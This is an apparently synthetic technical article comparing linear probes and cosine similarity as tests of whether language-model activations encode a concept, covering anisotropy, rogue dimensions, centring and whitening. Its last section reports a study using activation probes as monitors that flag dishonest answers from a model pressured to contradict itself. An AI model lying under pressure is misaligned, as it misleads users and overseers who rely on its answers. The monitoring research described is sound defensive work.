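# Linear probes and cosine similarity as tests of whether a language model encodes a concept category

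## What do a linear probe and a cosine-similarity analysis each measure?

Linear probing and cosine-similarity analysis both test whether the internal activity of a language model distinguishes one category of text from another, such as deductive from inductive arguments or true from false answers. Both use the lists of numbers that a model computes while it processes a text. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on those numbers to predict the category. Cosine similarity is a fixed formula that measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Researchers use both as evidence that a model "represents" a category, but the two methods measure different things and can give different answers on the same data.

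### From a text to an activation

Most current language models are transformers, networks that cut a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass it through a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a vector, a list of several thousand numbers (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, a much-studied open model from Meta), and every layer adds its output to that vector. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, write it as a sum:

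h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the token's initial vector, Attn_k is what layer k brings in from other token positions, and MLP_k is what the same layer computes at the token's own position. An activation is the residual-stream vector for one input at one layer, so a researcher who wants one activation per text must choose which layer and which token to record.

The choice of layer often matters less than expected. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) chose in advance a layer slightly before the middle of each of three models. They then repeated the analysis at ten depths and found that the best layer did almost no better than the one they had chosen. Other researchers record activations from many layers and compare them afterwards. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), a study of models that screen text for harmful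 content, records the input to each of 32 layers at two token positions, which gives 64 candidate activations per text.

Researchers usually use the last token's vector. In these models a position receives information only from the positions before it, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text. An alternative is to average over all the tokens. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) finds that trained probes do no better on averaged activations than on the last token, at least after compression to 64 dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker found that the last token separated their categories better than max pooling, which scores every token for the category and keeps only the highest score.

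A concept category is a label that the researcher gives to a group of inputs. Sadeghi and Becker, for example, used true and false answers to trivia-like questions, and positive and negative Yelp reviews. The model may not divide texts the same way. Barez and colleagues point out that a network may work with units of information that people have no name for. A category that is obvious to a person may also correspond to nothing in particular inside the model.

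### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the method its name, in work on image-recognition networks, and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The usual form today is logistic regression. For an activation h, the probe computes a score and turns it into a probability:

score = w·h + b

probability of the category = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

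The dot product w·h multiplies each coordinate of the activation h by its own weight and adds the results; b is a constant. Training chooses w and b so that the probe gives high probability to the correct labels, usually with a penalty on large weights, and does not change the language model. The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the points where the score w·h + b is zero form a flat boundary between the two predicted categories. For more than two categories, the probe has one weight vector per category and predicts the category with the highest score.

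*Unread or Unenforced?* fits the probe to the raw vector, while *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) first rescales every coordinate to the same variance. Without rescaling, a coordinate that varies little needs a large weight to have any influence. The penalty discourages large weights, so a probe fitted to the raw vector tends to rely more on coordinates that vary a lot.

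A probe's performance on its training examples is almost worthless as evidence, because with more dimensions than examples it can usually fit any labels. Researchers therefore score it on a held-out test set of inputs not used in training. When examples are few, they use cross-validation, rotating the split so that each input is in the test set at some point. Related inputs have to stay on the same side of the split. Sun and colleagues recorded many turns from each simulated conversation and kept them together. Otherwise a probe could score well by recognising the conversation.

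The simplest test score is accuracy, the share of held-out inputs that the probe classifies correctly. It depends on where the boundary falls and on how common each category is: if 90% of the test inputs belong to one category, a constant answer is 90% accurate. Many papers prefer AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, write as a probability:

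AUROC = Pr(score₊ > score₋) + ½ Pr(score₊ = score₋)

where score₊ belongs to a random positive example and score₋ to a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. Suppose two positive examples score 3 and 1, and two negative examples score 2 and −1. Three of the four positive–negative pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.75, and with the boundary at zero accuracy is 75% as well. Now add 10 to every score. All four examples land on the positive side and accuracy drops to 50%, while AUROC stays where it was. AUROC measures whether the direction orders the examples, and ignores whether the boundary sits in the right place.

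A category is linearly decodable when a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates predicts it on unseen inputs better than chance. This means an observer can read the category from the activations, whether or not the model uses that information.

### A category that no linear probe finds

A low probe score is harder to interpret than a high one. Barez and colleagues note that it can mean that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it. The standard illustration is the exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. In a toy model with two-dimensional activations, the first coordinate is +1 for questions and −1 for statements, and the second is +1 for English and −1 for French. The category "mixed" contains the inputs that are questions or English but not both.

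| Input | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| English question | +1 | +1 | matched |
| French statement | −1 | −1 | matched |
| English statement | −1 | +1 | mixed |
| French question | +1 | −1 | mixed |

The two matched points average to (0, 0), and so do the two mixed points, so comparing category averages shows no difference. A linear probe fails for the same reason. Its scores on the two points in each category add up to 2b, whatever its weights. To separate the categories, one sum would have to be positive and the other negative.

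*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, proves in general that categories have equal average activations if and only if no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess under any convex loss. Equal averages rule out a better linear predictor because, under a convex loss, replacing each activation with its category's average never raises the predictor's expected loss. If the averages are equal, the predictor then receives the same vector every time and can do no better than a constant guess.

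The rule applies to loss, and other scores can behave a little differently. In the toy example, a line that cuts off one corner classifies three of the four points correctly, but logistic regression trained to its optimum doesn't produce this line. It sets both weights to zero and gives every input a probability of one half. He and colleagues point out that a probe fitted this way has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on its training data, but that some other linear score may still rank the examples better than chance. For example, if one category scores 1, 1 and −2 and the other scores 0, 0 and 0, both average zero, but the first category has the higher score in six of the nine pairs.

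*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a real case much like the toy example, involving a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Researchers trained linear probes to predict whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white, and the error rates were high. Later probes succeeded when the labels "black" and "white" were replaced with "belongs to the player whose turn it is" and "belongs to the opponent". A piece's colour is an exclusive-or of its new label and whose turn it is, because a piece belonging to the player to move is black on black's turns and white on white's turns. The board was already linearly decodable when the first probes failed, but under categories they had not tested.

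A linear probe can read out an exclusive-or if the model has already computed it. If a third coordinate held the product of the first two, for example, it would be +1 for every matched input and −1 for every mixed one, and the probe would need only that coordinate. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports earlier observations that directions encoding an exclusive-or are common in language models. In the paper's own small network, reading out the exclusive-or requires considerably larger weights than reading out a basic feature, so a penalty on large weights tends to make a probe use the basic feature instead.

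### Cosine similarity and its three uses

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The vectors' lengths don't affect it, so (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a similarity of 1. Researchers apply the same formula to three kinds of vector pair, and the results measure different things.

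Cosine similarity can be used to compare pairs of activations. The researcher computes the similarity of every two inputs and checks whether pairs from the same category are more alike, on average, than pairs from different categories. A variant uses nearest neighbours. Sun and colleagues had three chat models hold conversations as 30 invented characters, then predicted the character behind each activation from the 5, 10 or 20 activations most similar to it. The two methods can disagree. With a hundred inputs near each corner of the exclusive-or example, pairs within a category have similarities near 1 or near −1 in about equal numbers, so their average is roughly 0. Pairs from different categories also have similarities near 0, so the averages don't distinguish the categories. But each input's nearest neighbours are at its own corner and share its category, so a neighbour vote classifies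 almost every input correctly, even though a linear probe cannot separate the categories.

Researchers also use cosine similarity to compare an activation h with the average activation of each category, and assign the input to the category whose average is more similar. With two categories, this method is a linear probe with weight vector m₁ − m₀ and no constant term, where m₁ and m₀ are the two averages, each scaled to length one. The length of h cancels when the two similarities are compared, so h is more similar to m₁ than to m₀ exactly when h·(m₁ − m₀) > 0. The averages depend on the labels, so a fair test of this method also needs held-out inputs.

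Finally, cosine similarity can compare two learned directions, such as the weight vectors of two probes. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) does this for eight types of category, because probes for the same visual concept are expected to point in similar directions. The calculation uses no individual inputs. It measures how closely the two directions align, which can be low even when both work equally well. For example, in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of errors in medical question answering, probe weights had cosine similarities of only 0.23 to 0.54 with directions obtained by contrasting groups of examples, yet the two classified errors with almost the same accuracy, 51.2% and 51.5%.

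Cosine analysis of activations is often called "unsupervised", which is accurate in the narrow sense that no step fits weights to the labels. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes such methods as probes without parameters, which avoid some of the doubts about what a trained classifier has learned by itself. But the researcher still needs the labels to sort the similarities into "within" and "between" categories, and if the analysis uses category averages, the labels also determine which activations are averaged into each vector. A researcher who tries several layers and reports the one with the widest gap between within-category and between-category similarity has also used the labels to choose the layer.

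### One direction or all of them

The difference between the two methods comes down to how many directions count. Let w be a probe direction of length one, and describe the activations by perpendicular axes of which the first runs along w. The dot product at the heart of cosine similarity is then

u·v = (u·w)(v·w) + the products along all the other axes

The probe's score depends only on the first axis. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, cosine similarity also includes terms from the other 4,095 axes, which may reflect topic, length, style or anything else in the activations. It can't weight the category's axis more heavily than the others. If activations are concentrated around a few directions shared by all inputs (anisotropy), those directions can dominate the sum.

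The dot product of two activations u and v can also be understood as an average over random readout directions. If a direction r has independent random coordinates with mean zero and variance one, the product of the two readings r·u and r·v averages to exactly u·v. The dot product therefore measures how far two activations agree across all linear readouts, while a probe uses only one. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) derives a related result for comparisons between whole networks, showing that some popular similarity measures amount to an average, over many possible targets, of how similarly each target can be decoded from the two networks' activations.

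A probe tests whether some direction separates the categories, and cosine similarity tests whether the categories stand out when all directions are included. A category can easily pass the first test and do poorly on the second. Sun and colleagues found this pattern in all three of their models, where probes recovered the characters better than cosine neighbours did from the same activations. But with a few dozen examples and thousands of dimensions, a probe will nearly always find a direction that separates the training examples, whether or not the model encodes the category.

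## Why can cosine similarity miss a category that a probe finds?

Cosine similarity misses a category when the category moves activations consistently but only slightly, compared with everything else that the activations contain. Suppose that activations have 6,400 dimensions and that each one is the sum of a large vector shared by all inputs, a small vector that depends on the category, and noise:

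category A: h = 100u + e + noise

category B: h = 100u − e + noise

Here u and e are perpendicular vectors of length one. The noise is independent in every dimension, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.25. A typical activation is about 102 units long, and the two categories lie only 2 units apart, along e.

A probe with direction e hardly ever makes a mistake. Its score is +1 or −1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, so an error requires noise of four standard deviations in the wrong direction. That happens for about 3 inputs in 100,000, which makes the probe 99.997% accurate. (A real probe has to estimate e from examples, which is much harder when there are few of them.)

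Now take the cosine similarity of two inputs. Their dot product averages 100² + 1 = 10,001 if they share a category and 100² − 1 = 9,999 if they don't. The squared length of an activation is about 10,401: 10,000 from u, 1 from e, and 6,400 × 0.25² = 400 from the noise. The expected similarities are therefore

within a category: 10,001 / 10,401 ≈ 0.9615

between categories: 9,999 / 10,401 ≈ 0.9613

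Both round to 0.96. The difference of 0.0002 is also small compared with the noise, which gives individual pairs a standard deviation of about 0.0007.

Centring subtracts the average activation from every activation. If the categories are equally large, that average is the shared vector, 100u, so only ±e and the noise remain. The squared length falls to about 401. The expected dot product is now +1 within a category and −1 between categories, so the expected cosine similarities are about +0.0025 and −0.0025. But a single pair's cosine similarity is still mostly noise. The noise adds 6,400 products to the dot product, each with a standard deviation of 0.25² = 0.0625, so their sum has a standard deviation of 0.0625 × √6,400 = 5. Dividing by 401 gives a standard deviation of about 0.0125 for the cosine similarity, five times the size of its expected value. Guessing from its sign whether two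 inputs share a category would be right about 58% of the time.

*Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) derives the same kind of spread for word vectors. In its setting, each of the d coordinate products has a standard deviation of 1/d. If the products are uncorrelated, their sum has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.0125 for 6,400 dimensions.

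Averaging cosine similarity over many pairs does reveal the category. With 50 inputs in each of two categories, there are 2,450 pairs within categories and 2,500 between them, and the gap of 0.005 between the two averages is more than ten times its standard error. Centring makes the gap about 26 times larger, but it also makes the spread of the similarities about 18 times larger, so the gap grows only from about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations.

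### Size against signal

The same reasoning works for any two categories. Choose perpendicular axes along which the variation inside a category is uncorrelated. On axis k, let Δ_k be the difference between the two category averages and σ_k the standard deviation inside a category, assumed equal for both. For centred activations, the dot product of a pair then behaves as follows:

average within categories minus average between them = ½(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + …)

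standard deviation of a single pair ≈ √(σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …)

In the example these are ½ × 2² = 2 and √(6,400 × 0.25⁴) = 5. An axis that carries no information about the category has Δ_k = 0, so it adds nothing to the first quantity but still adds to the second. An axis with ten times the standard deviation of another adds ten thousand times as much under the square root. A few high-variance axes can therefore make cosine similarity miss a category that is clear on an axis with lower variance.

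A linear score w·h can avoid this problem, because its weights are free. Fisher's linear discriminant is the choice of weights that makes the difference between the category averages as large as possible relative to the spread inside the categories. On the axes above, the best weight is

w_k = Δ_k / σ_k²

and in any other coordinates it is

w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the average activation of one category minus that of the other, and Σ_W is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies inside a category and how the coordinates vary together. An axis without category information gets a weight of zero, however large it is. If activations in both categories follow normal distributions with the same covariance, Sadeghi and Becker note, no other score reaches a higher AUROC. With equally common categories the accuracy is then Φ(D/2), where Φ is the cumulative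 probability of the standard normal distribution and

D² = Δ₁²/σ₁² + Δ₂²/σ₂² + …

In the example D is 2/0.25 = 8, and Φ(4) is the 99.997% found above.

In that example the noise is equally strong on every axis, so Fisher's direction and the difference of means point the same way. They differ when the noise is uneven. For example, the averages might differ by 4 on one axis, where the standard deviation is 10, and by 1 on another, where it is 0.25. The difference of means gives these axes weights of 4 and 1, so noise from the first axis dominates the score, which is 58% accurate. Fisher's direction gives them weights of 0.04 and 16, and its score is 98% accurate.

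Real activations show a similar loss. Sadeghi and Becker computed both directions from the same activations for the answers and reviews in their study. In all three models, a regularised version of Fisher's discriminant reached a held-out AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference of means. A researcher who centres activations from equally large categories and compares each activation with the category averages by cosine is also relying on the difference of means. Both methods had access to the labels, so the gap in AUROC reflects the loss from ignoring within-category noise.

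An ordinary logistic-regression probe lies between the two. With unlimited data from the normal distributions just described, it finds Fisher's direction. With fewer examples than dimensions, the penalty on large weights pulls it towards high-variance directions. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that for the same effect on the score, a direction with a hundredth of the variance incurs a hundred times the penalty. So a probe can have a milder form of cosine similarity's bias, and a strong penalty can make it miss a small, reliable signal.

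A property can become easier to decode while taking up a smaller share of the variance. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) reports that within one family of encoders (networks that turn inputs into vectors), the tested factors can be decoded better from the larger encoders but account for a smaller share of their variance. Cosine similarity could therefore make these factors look weaker as the encoders grow.

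Cosine similarity also depends on how each dimension is scaled. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies matrix factorisation, a linear method in which a recommender system predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of two learned vectors. Under one common training objective, multiplying a dimension of the user vectors by a constant and dividing the same dimension of the item vectors by it leaves every prediction unchanged but alters the cosines between items. In the full-rank model, one such rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items zero. A second objective, which penalises the two sets of vectors separately, doesn't allow this rescaling, so the cosines are unique. The proofs cover linear models, and the experiments use simulated data. Steck and colleagues expect similar problems in deep networks,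 but their results don't show that a language model's cosines are arbitrary.

### How anisotropic are real activations?

The vector 100u in the example stands for anisotropy. Let μ be the average activation and s² the average squared distance of activations from it. The expected cosine similarity of two random inputs is then roughly

‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + s²)

Cosine similarity is high when activations are much farther from the origin than from each other. In the example, it is 10,000/10,401, or 0.96.

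Similarities measured in real models are often lower than that, but still far from zero. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) finds an average similarity of 0.75 between random text activations in the middle layers of UniAR, a model that handles both text and images. Even a random text activation and a random image activation have a similarity of 0.65. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a language model represents demographic groups, the average of 169 last-token activations is 0.95 times as long as a typical activation. This implies a similarity of about 0.95², or 0.90, which matches the median measured at layer 17.

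Anisotropy also varies from layer to layer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages the activations of each vocabulary item and measures how far these averages lie from their common centre. In GPT-2, the typical distance is about 0.8 times the centre's distance from the origin in early and middle layers, and 0.3 times at the last layer. By the formula above, two random items would have a similarity of about 0.6 in the earlier layers and 0.9 at the last. A similarity of 0.8 would therefore be above average in the earlier layers but below average at the last, so a raw value is hard to interpret without the average for unrelated inputs at the same layer.

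Text length can also distort cosine similarity when activations are averaged over a text's tokens. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) shows that under anisotropy, the similarity between such averages rises with the number of tokens, whatever the texts are about, because averaging partly cancels the tokens' individual deviations but keeps their shared component. If the shared component is as long as a typical deviation and the deviations are independent, the expected similarity is 0.5 between two single tokens, about 0.91 between two averages over 10 tokens, and about 0.99 between two averages over 100 tokens. If one category has longer texts than another, the difference in length alone will make its members look more alike.

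### Rogue dimensions

The shared component can involve thousands of coordinates or be concentrated in a single one. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined four language models of the time, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, each with 768 dimensions. They split each cosine similarity by coordinate, so that coordinate i contributes

u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Timkey and van Schijndel measured what share of the average cosine similarity between tokens came from each coordinate, using 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each would supply 0.13%. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied 99.0% and 99.6%. They called such coordinates rogue dimensions. In XLNet's final layer, the largest one has an average value of 180, while the other coordinates average −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. In Word2Vec,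 an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, the largest share from any coordinate is about 3%.

A coordinate with a large but constant value pushes all similarities towards 1, but hardly affects which pairs are more similar than others. A large coordinate that also varies a lot can determine the ranking of pairs by itself. To tell the two cases apart, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the coordinates with the largest contributions and correlated the new similarities with the original ones. The squared correlation, r², is the share of the variation in the original similarities that the remaining coordinates explain.

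| Vectors | r² with 1 coordinate removed | 3 removed | 5 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.819 | 0.232 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.213 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.566 | 0.301 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Word2Vec | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.988 |

In XLNet's final layer, the other 767 coordinates explain less than 3% of the differences in similarity between pairs. In GPT-2 it takes three coordinates to produce a comparable, though weaker, effect. (The published values for three and five removed coordinates are identical for all four transformers, which may be a mistake in the paper, so the last column should not carry much weight.)

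Timkey and van Schijndel tested how heavily the models rely on these coordinates by setting one coordinate at a time to zero and measuring how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity had almost no effect on the predictions. In BERT, the mismatch between influence on cosine similarity and effect on predictions was smaller. The dominant coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. A cosine analysis of such a layer could therefore separate texts that end in a full stop from texts that don't, without detecting the category under study.

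All four models are old and small, but newer ones also have coordinates with extreme values. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes a few coordinates in the intermediate layers of Llama and Qwen models whose values exceed the typical scale by several orders of magnitude. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds such values in every token's vector in the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families, and finds that they grow with model size.

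How much this matters depends on the model. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) compared 19 similarity metrics on 19 text encoders, from small sentence encoders to language models with seven billion parameters. Parupudi scored each metric by its rank correlation with labels for similarity, paraphrase or logical entailment on sentence pairs from seven datasets. Parupudi counts an encoder as anisotropic if its highest-variance coordinate holds more than 1% of the total variance. On the nine anisotropic encoders, the best alternative metric beat cosine by 0.055 on average. On the other ten, the advantage was only 0.001.

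Choosing the best of 18 alternatives after the fact exaggerates the advantage, but not by much here. A single metric, which replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector, gained 0.053 on the anisotropic encoders. Ranking limits the influence of a rogue dimension because a huge value counts only as the highest rank.

Across the 19 encoders, the gain tended to be larger when the top coordinate held a larger share of the variance, with a rank correlation of 0.86 and a linear correlation of 0.95. GPT-2 is an outlier, with 41% of its variance in one coordinate, but the linear correlation is still 0.91 without it. Model size doesn't explain the pattern, because the alternatives gained 0.067 on Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.004 on SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which is about the same size and was trained for comparing texts.

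Parupudi then removed the ten directions with the highest variance from each encoder's vectors. On the anisotropic encoders, cosine's average score rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the alternatives' advantage over it shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank that advantage by only 10%, so the effect comes from removing those particular directions, not from having fewer directions. This is good evidence that a few dominant directions damage cosine similarity, although removing them also deletes any other information they carry. On the encoders that weren't anisotropic, the same step lowered cosine's score by 0.014, apparently because the removed directions carried useful information.

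The target in all seven datasets is a relation between the meanings of two sentences. Many directions can contribute to this broad property, whereas membership of a category may depend on only one. The removal test shows that cosine similarity measures overall meaning better without the dominant directions, but a narrow category may still not stand out. In the worked example, centring removes the dominant direction completely, yet the cosine similarity of a single pair still gives almost no information about the category.

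### What centring, standardisation and whitening repair

Cosine similarity measures angles from the origin. If a model's vectors have a large average, they all point in nearly the same direction, which *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) compares to looking at the stars of a distant galaxy. Centring subtracts the average from every vector, which reveals their differences in direction. But it doesn't change the variance of any coordinate, so a few coordinates with high variance can still dominate the similarities. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, Timkey and van Schijndel found that one to three coordinates still controlled the similarities after centring.

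The result also depends on the mix of inputs used to compute the average. If 90% of the inputs in the worked example belonged to category A, the average would be 100u + 0.8e. Centring would then leave category A activations with only 0.2e of their signal, and the expected similarity between two of them would be about 0.0001, compared with 0.0025 in the balanced case. Subtracting the mean of the two category averages instead avoids this, but requires the labels.

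Centring can also improve an overall result while making the comparison of interest worse. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, centring raised the correlation between the model's similarities and survey data from 0.185 to 0.301 across all demographic groups. But the relevant comparisons were between groups of the same type, such as one age group with another or one political party with another. Centring lowered the correlation within all three types tested, in one case from 0.455 to 0.375, so the study kept the uncentred activations.

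Per-coordinate standardisation centres each coordinate, then divides it by its standard deviation. This corrects rogue dimensions directly, because every coordinate then has a variance of one. Timkey and van Schijndel compared the models' similarities with human ratings of how alike words are, and standardisation was the most successful correction they tried. It improved the match in nearly all layers, but not in the early layers of BERT. After standardisation, the final layers, which had seemed to lose information about word meaning, matched the ratings as well as the middle layers or better.

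But standardisation works only on the coordinates as the model stores them. *Ablating Archetypes* objects that these axes are arbitrary in the residual stream, so there is no geometric reason to equalise the variance along them rather than along any others. In the worked example, if e involves all 6,400 coordinates equally, standardisation barely changes the centred similarities of ±0.0025. If e lies along one coordinate, that coordinate has a variance of about 1.06, against 0.06 for the others. Standardisation removes this difference, and the expected similarities fall to about ±0.00015. Rogue dimensions suggest that the stored axes aren't entirely arbitrary in practice, since extreme values concentrate on a few of them. But there is usually no reason to expect a category's direction to match a single coordinate.

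Standardisation also leaves correlations between coordinates in place. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010) shows that once coordinates are standardised, a classifier that ignores their correlations matches Fisher's discriminant only when the difference of means is an eigenvector of the correlation matrix. Suppose two coordinates have a variance of one and a correlation of 0.98 inside each category, and the category averages differ by 0.4 on the first coordinate and not at all on the second. The difference of means uses only the first coordinate and is 58% accurate. Fisher's discriminant subtracts 0.98 times the second coordinate from the first, which cancels most of the shared noise and raises accuracy to 84%, even though the second coordinate can't distinguish the categories by itself.

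Whitening removes the correlations too. It changes the axes to uncorrelated ones and rescales each to a variance of one. Comparing an activation with the category averages then amounts to using Fisher's discriminant. If the whitening step multiplies activations by Σ_W^(−1/2), the difference between the category averages becomes Σ_W^(−1/2) Δμ, and its dot product with a whitened activation is

(Σ_W^(−1/2) h) · (Σ_W^(−1/2) Δμ) = h · Σ_W⁻¹ Δμ

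which is Fisher's score. Whitening usually uses the covariance of all activations together instead of Σ_W, so it needs no labels. This gives the same direction, because the two matrices differ only by a term along Δμ. The same weighting by covariance underlies Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use to compare probe directions.

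Whitening doesn't help similarities between pairs of activations in the same way. In the worked example, whitening with the covariance of all activations reduces the expected similarities from ±0.0025 to ±0.00015, while the spread across individual pairs stays at 0.0125. Before whitening, the category's direction has slightly more variance than the others because the category itself adds some, and whitening removes this difference. Whitening also stops a few directions from dominating the sum, but the category's direction is still only one of thousands. This dilution could explain why probes still outperformed cosine neighbours in the dialogue experiments by Sun and colleagues after centring, after scaling activations to length one, and after removing the dominant directions.

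### Whitening a small sample

Whitening also needs far more data than the other corrections. After centring, n activations span at most n − 1 dimensions. With 50 texts and 4,096 dimensions, the sample has no variance at all in at least 4,047 directions, and the covariance matrix has no inverse. A researcher can restrict whitening to the directions that do vary, but a proof by Holstege and colleagues implies a striking result. If the centred activations span all n − 1 dimensions, every pair of them has the same cosine similarity after whitening:

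cos = −1 / (n − 1)

For 50 texts this is about −0.02 whether or not the two texts share a category, so the procedure removes all the information that comparing pairs could use.

Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, prove the equivalent result without centring, where all the whitened examples are perpendicular to one another. They also show that if the training and test examples are whitened together and don't outnumber the dimensions, a classifier trained in the standard way can't predict the test labels at all. The classifier can still generalise somewhat if the whitening is based on the training examples alone. The harm should be minimal only when examples greatly outnumber dimensions.

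Fisher's discriminant needs the same inverse, so it has the same difficulty. Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, prove that when the number of variables grows faster than the number of observations, a classifier that ignores all correlations greatly outperforms Fisher's rule under broad conditions. *Sequential Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions Using Individual Discriminant Functions* (2022) states that the error rate of Fisher's rule approaches one half, no better than guessing, as the ratio of variables to observations increases without limit. Fisher's rule is optimal only when the covariance is known, and a few dozen examples are too few to estimate it reliably.

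Shrinkage offers a compromise. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) uses a standard version, which mixes the estimated covariance with one that is equal in all directions:

Σ_λ = (1 − λ) Σ_W + λ (tr(Σ_W)/q) I

Here tr(Σ_W) is the sum of the variances, q is the number of dimensions, and I is the identity matrix. At λ = 0 the covariance is unchanged. At λ = 1 all directions count equally, and Fisher's discriminant reduces to the difference of means. Intermediate values keep directions with almost no measured variance from getting enormous weights. Sadeghi and Becker added a multiple of the identity matrix to the covariance and varied the amount. Their probes worked best when the added variance was about equal to the average variance per dimension, so the best direction was between Fisher's original discriminant and the difference of means.

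Holstege and colleagues adjusted each direction's variance separately and tested whether whitening makes probes more robust. In Waterbirds, one of the datasets they used, the background of a bird picture usually matches the type of bird, so a probe can succeed by recognising the background. Whitening raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points compared with no preprocessing, and by 23.6 points compared with standardisation. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the difference was not statistically significant. The gains are compatible with the warning by Wadia and colleagues, who analysed whitening without shrinkage. They also depend on the misleading feature having high variance, which background apparently does in Waterbirds.

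Whitening with the overall covariance needs no labels, so a researcher with only 50 labelled arguments can estimate the covariance from many thousands of unlabelled texts, provided they resemble the arguments in length, format and subject. If they don't, whitening won't equalise the variance among the arguments, and directions that vary a lot among them but little in the larger corpus will dominate the comparison again.

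## What happens when both methods are applied to the same activations?

### Spam and dishonesty from a few examples

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, compared a cosine-similarity classifier with three types of trained probe to find out whether a developer who has many harmless examples but only a few harmful ones could detect rare misbehaviour in an AI system. The classifiers had to recognise spam among the Enron emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9b, an open model from Google, and dishonest answers from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The dishonesty task used MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict the answers it gives to neutral questions.

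Most of the probes first pool a text's token activations into a single vector h. Tyagi and Heimersheim tried four ways of pooling: the average, the maximum, the last token and a weighted average. The probes then compute their scores as follows:

| Probe | Score |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | cos(h, a₊) − cos(h, a₋) |
| Linear | w·h |
| Sparse autoencoder | w·f |
| Attention | Σ α_t (v·h_t), with α_t proportional to exp(q·h_t) |

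Here a₊ and a₋ are the average pooled activations of the positive and negative training examples. The linear probe learns its weights w by logistic regression. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts an activation into a long list of features, most of them zero. The sparse autoencoder probe fits weights to f, the 1,024 features that differ most between the categories. The attention probe does its own pooling. It learns a vector q that sets how much each token t counts and a vector v that scores the token. The other three probe types are each combined with four ways of pooling, which makes 13 probes in total.

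Each training set contained 1 to 150 positive examples and either an equal number of negatives or a large fixed number (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). Every test set was half positive. The table gives the average gain from using the larger number of negatives for the five probes with the highest AUROC. Recall is the share of positives that a probe correctly flags when it wrongly flags 1% of negatives.

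| Task | Positives | Gain in AUROC | Gain in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| Dishonesty | 1–10 | 0.055 | 0.034 |
| Dishonesty | 50–150 | 0.007 | 0.041 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 1–10 | 0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

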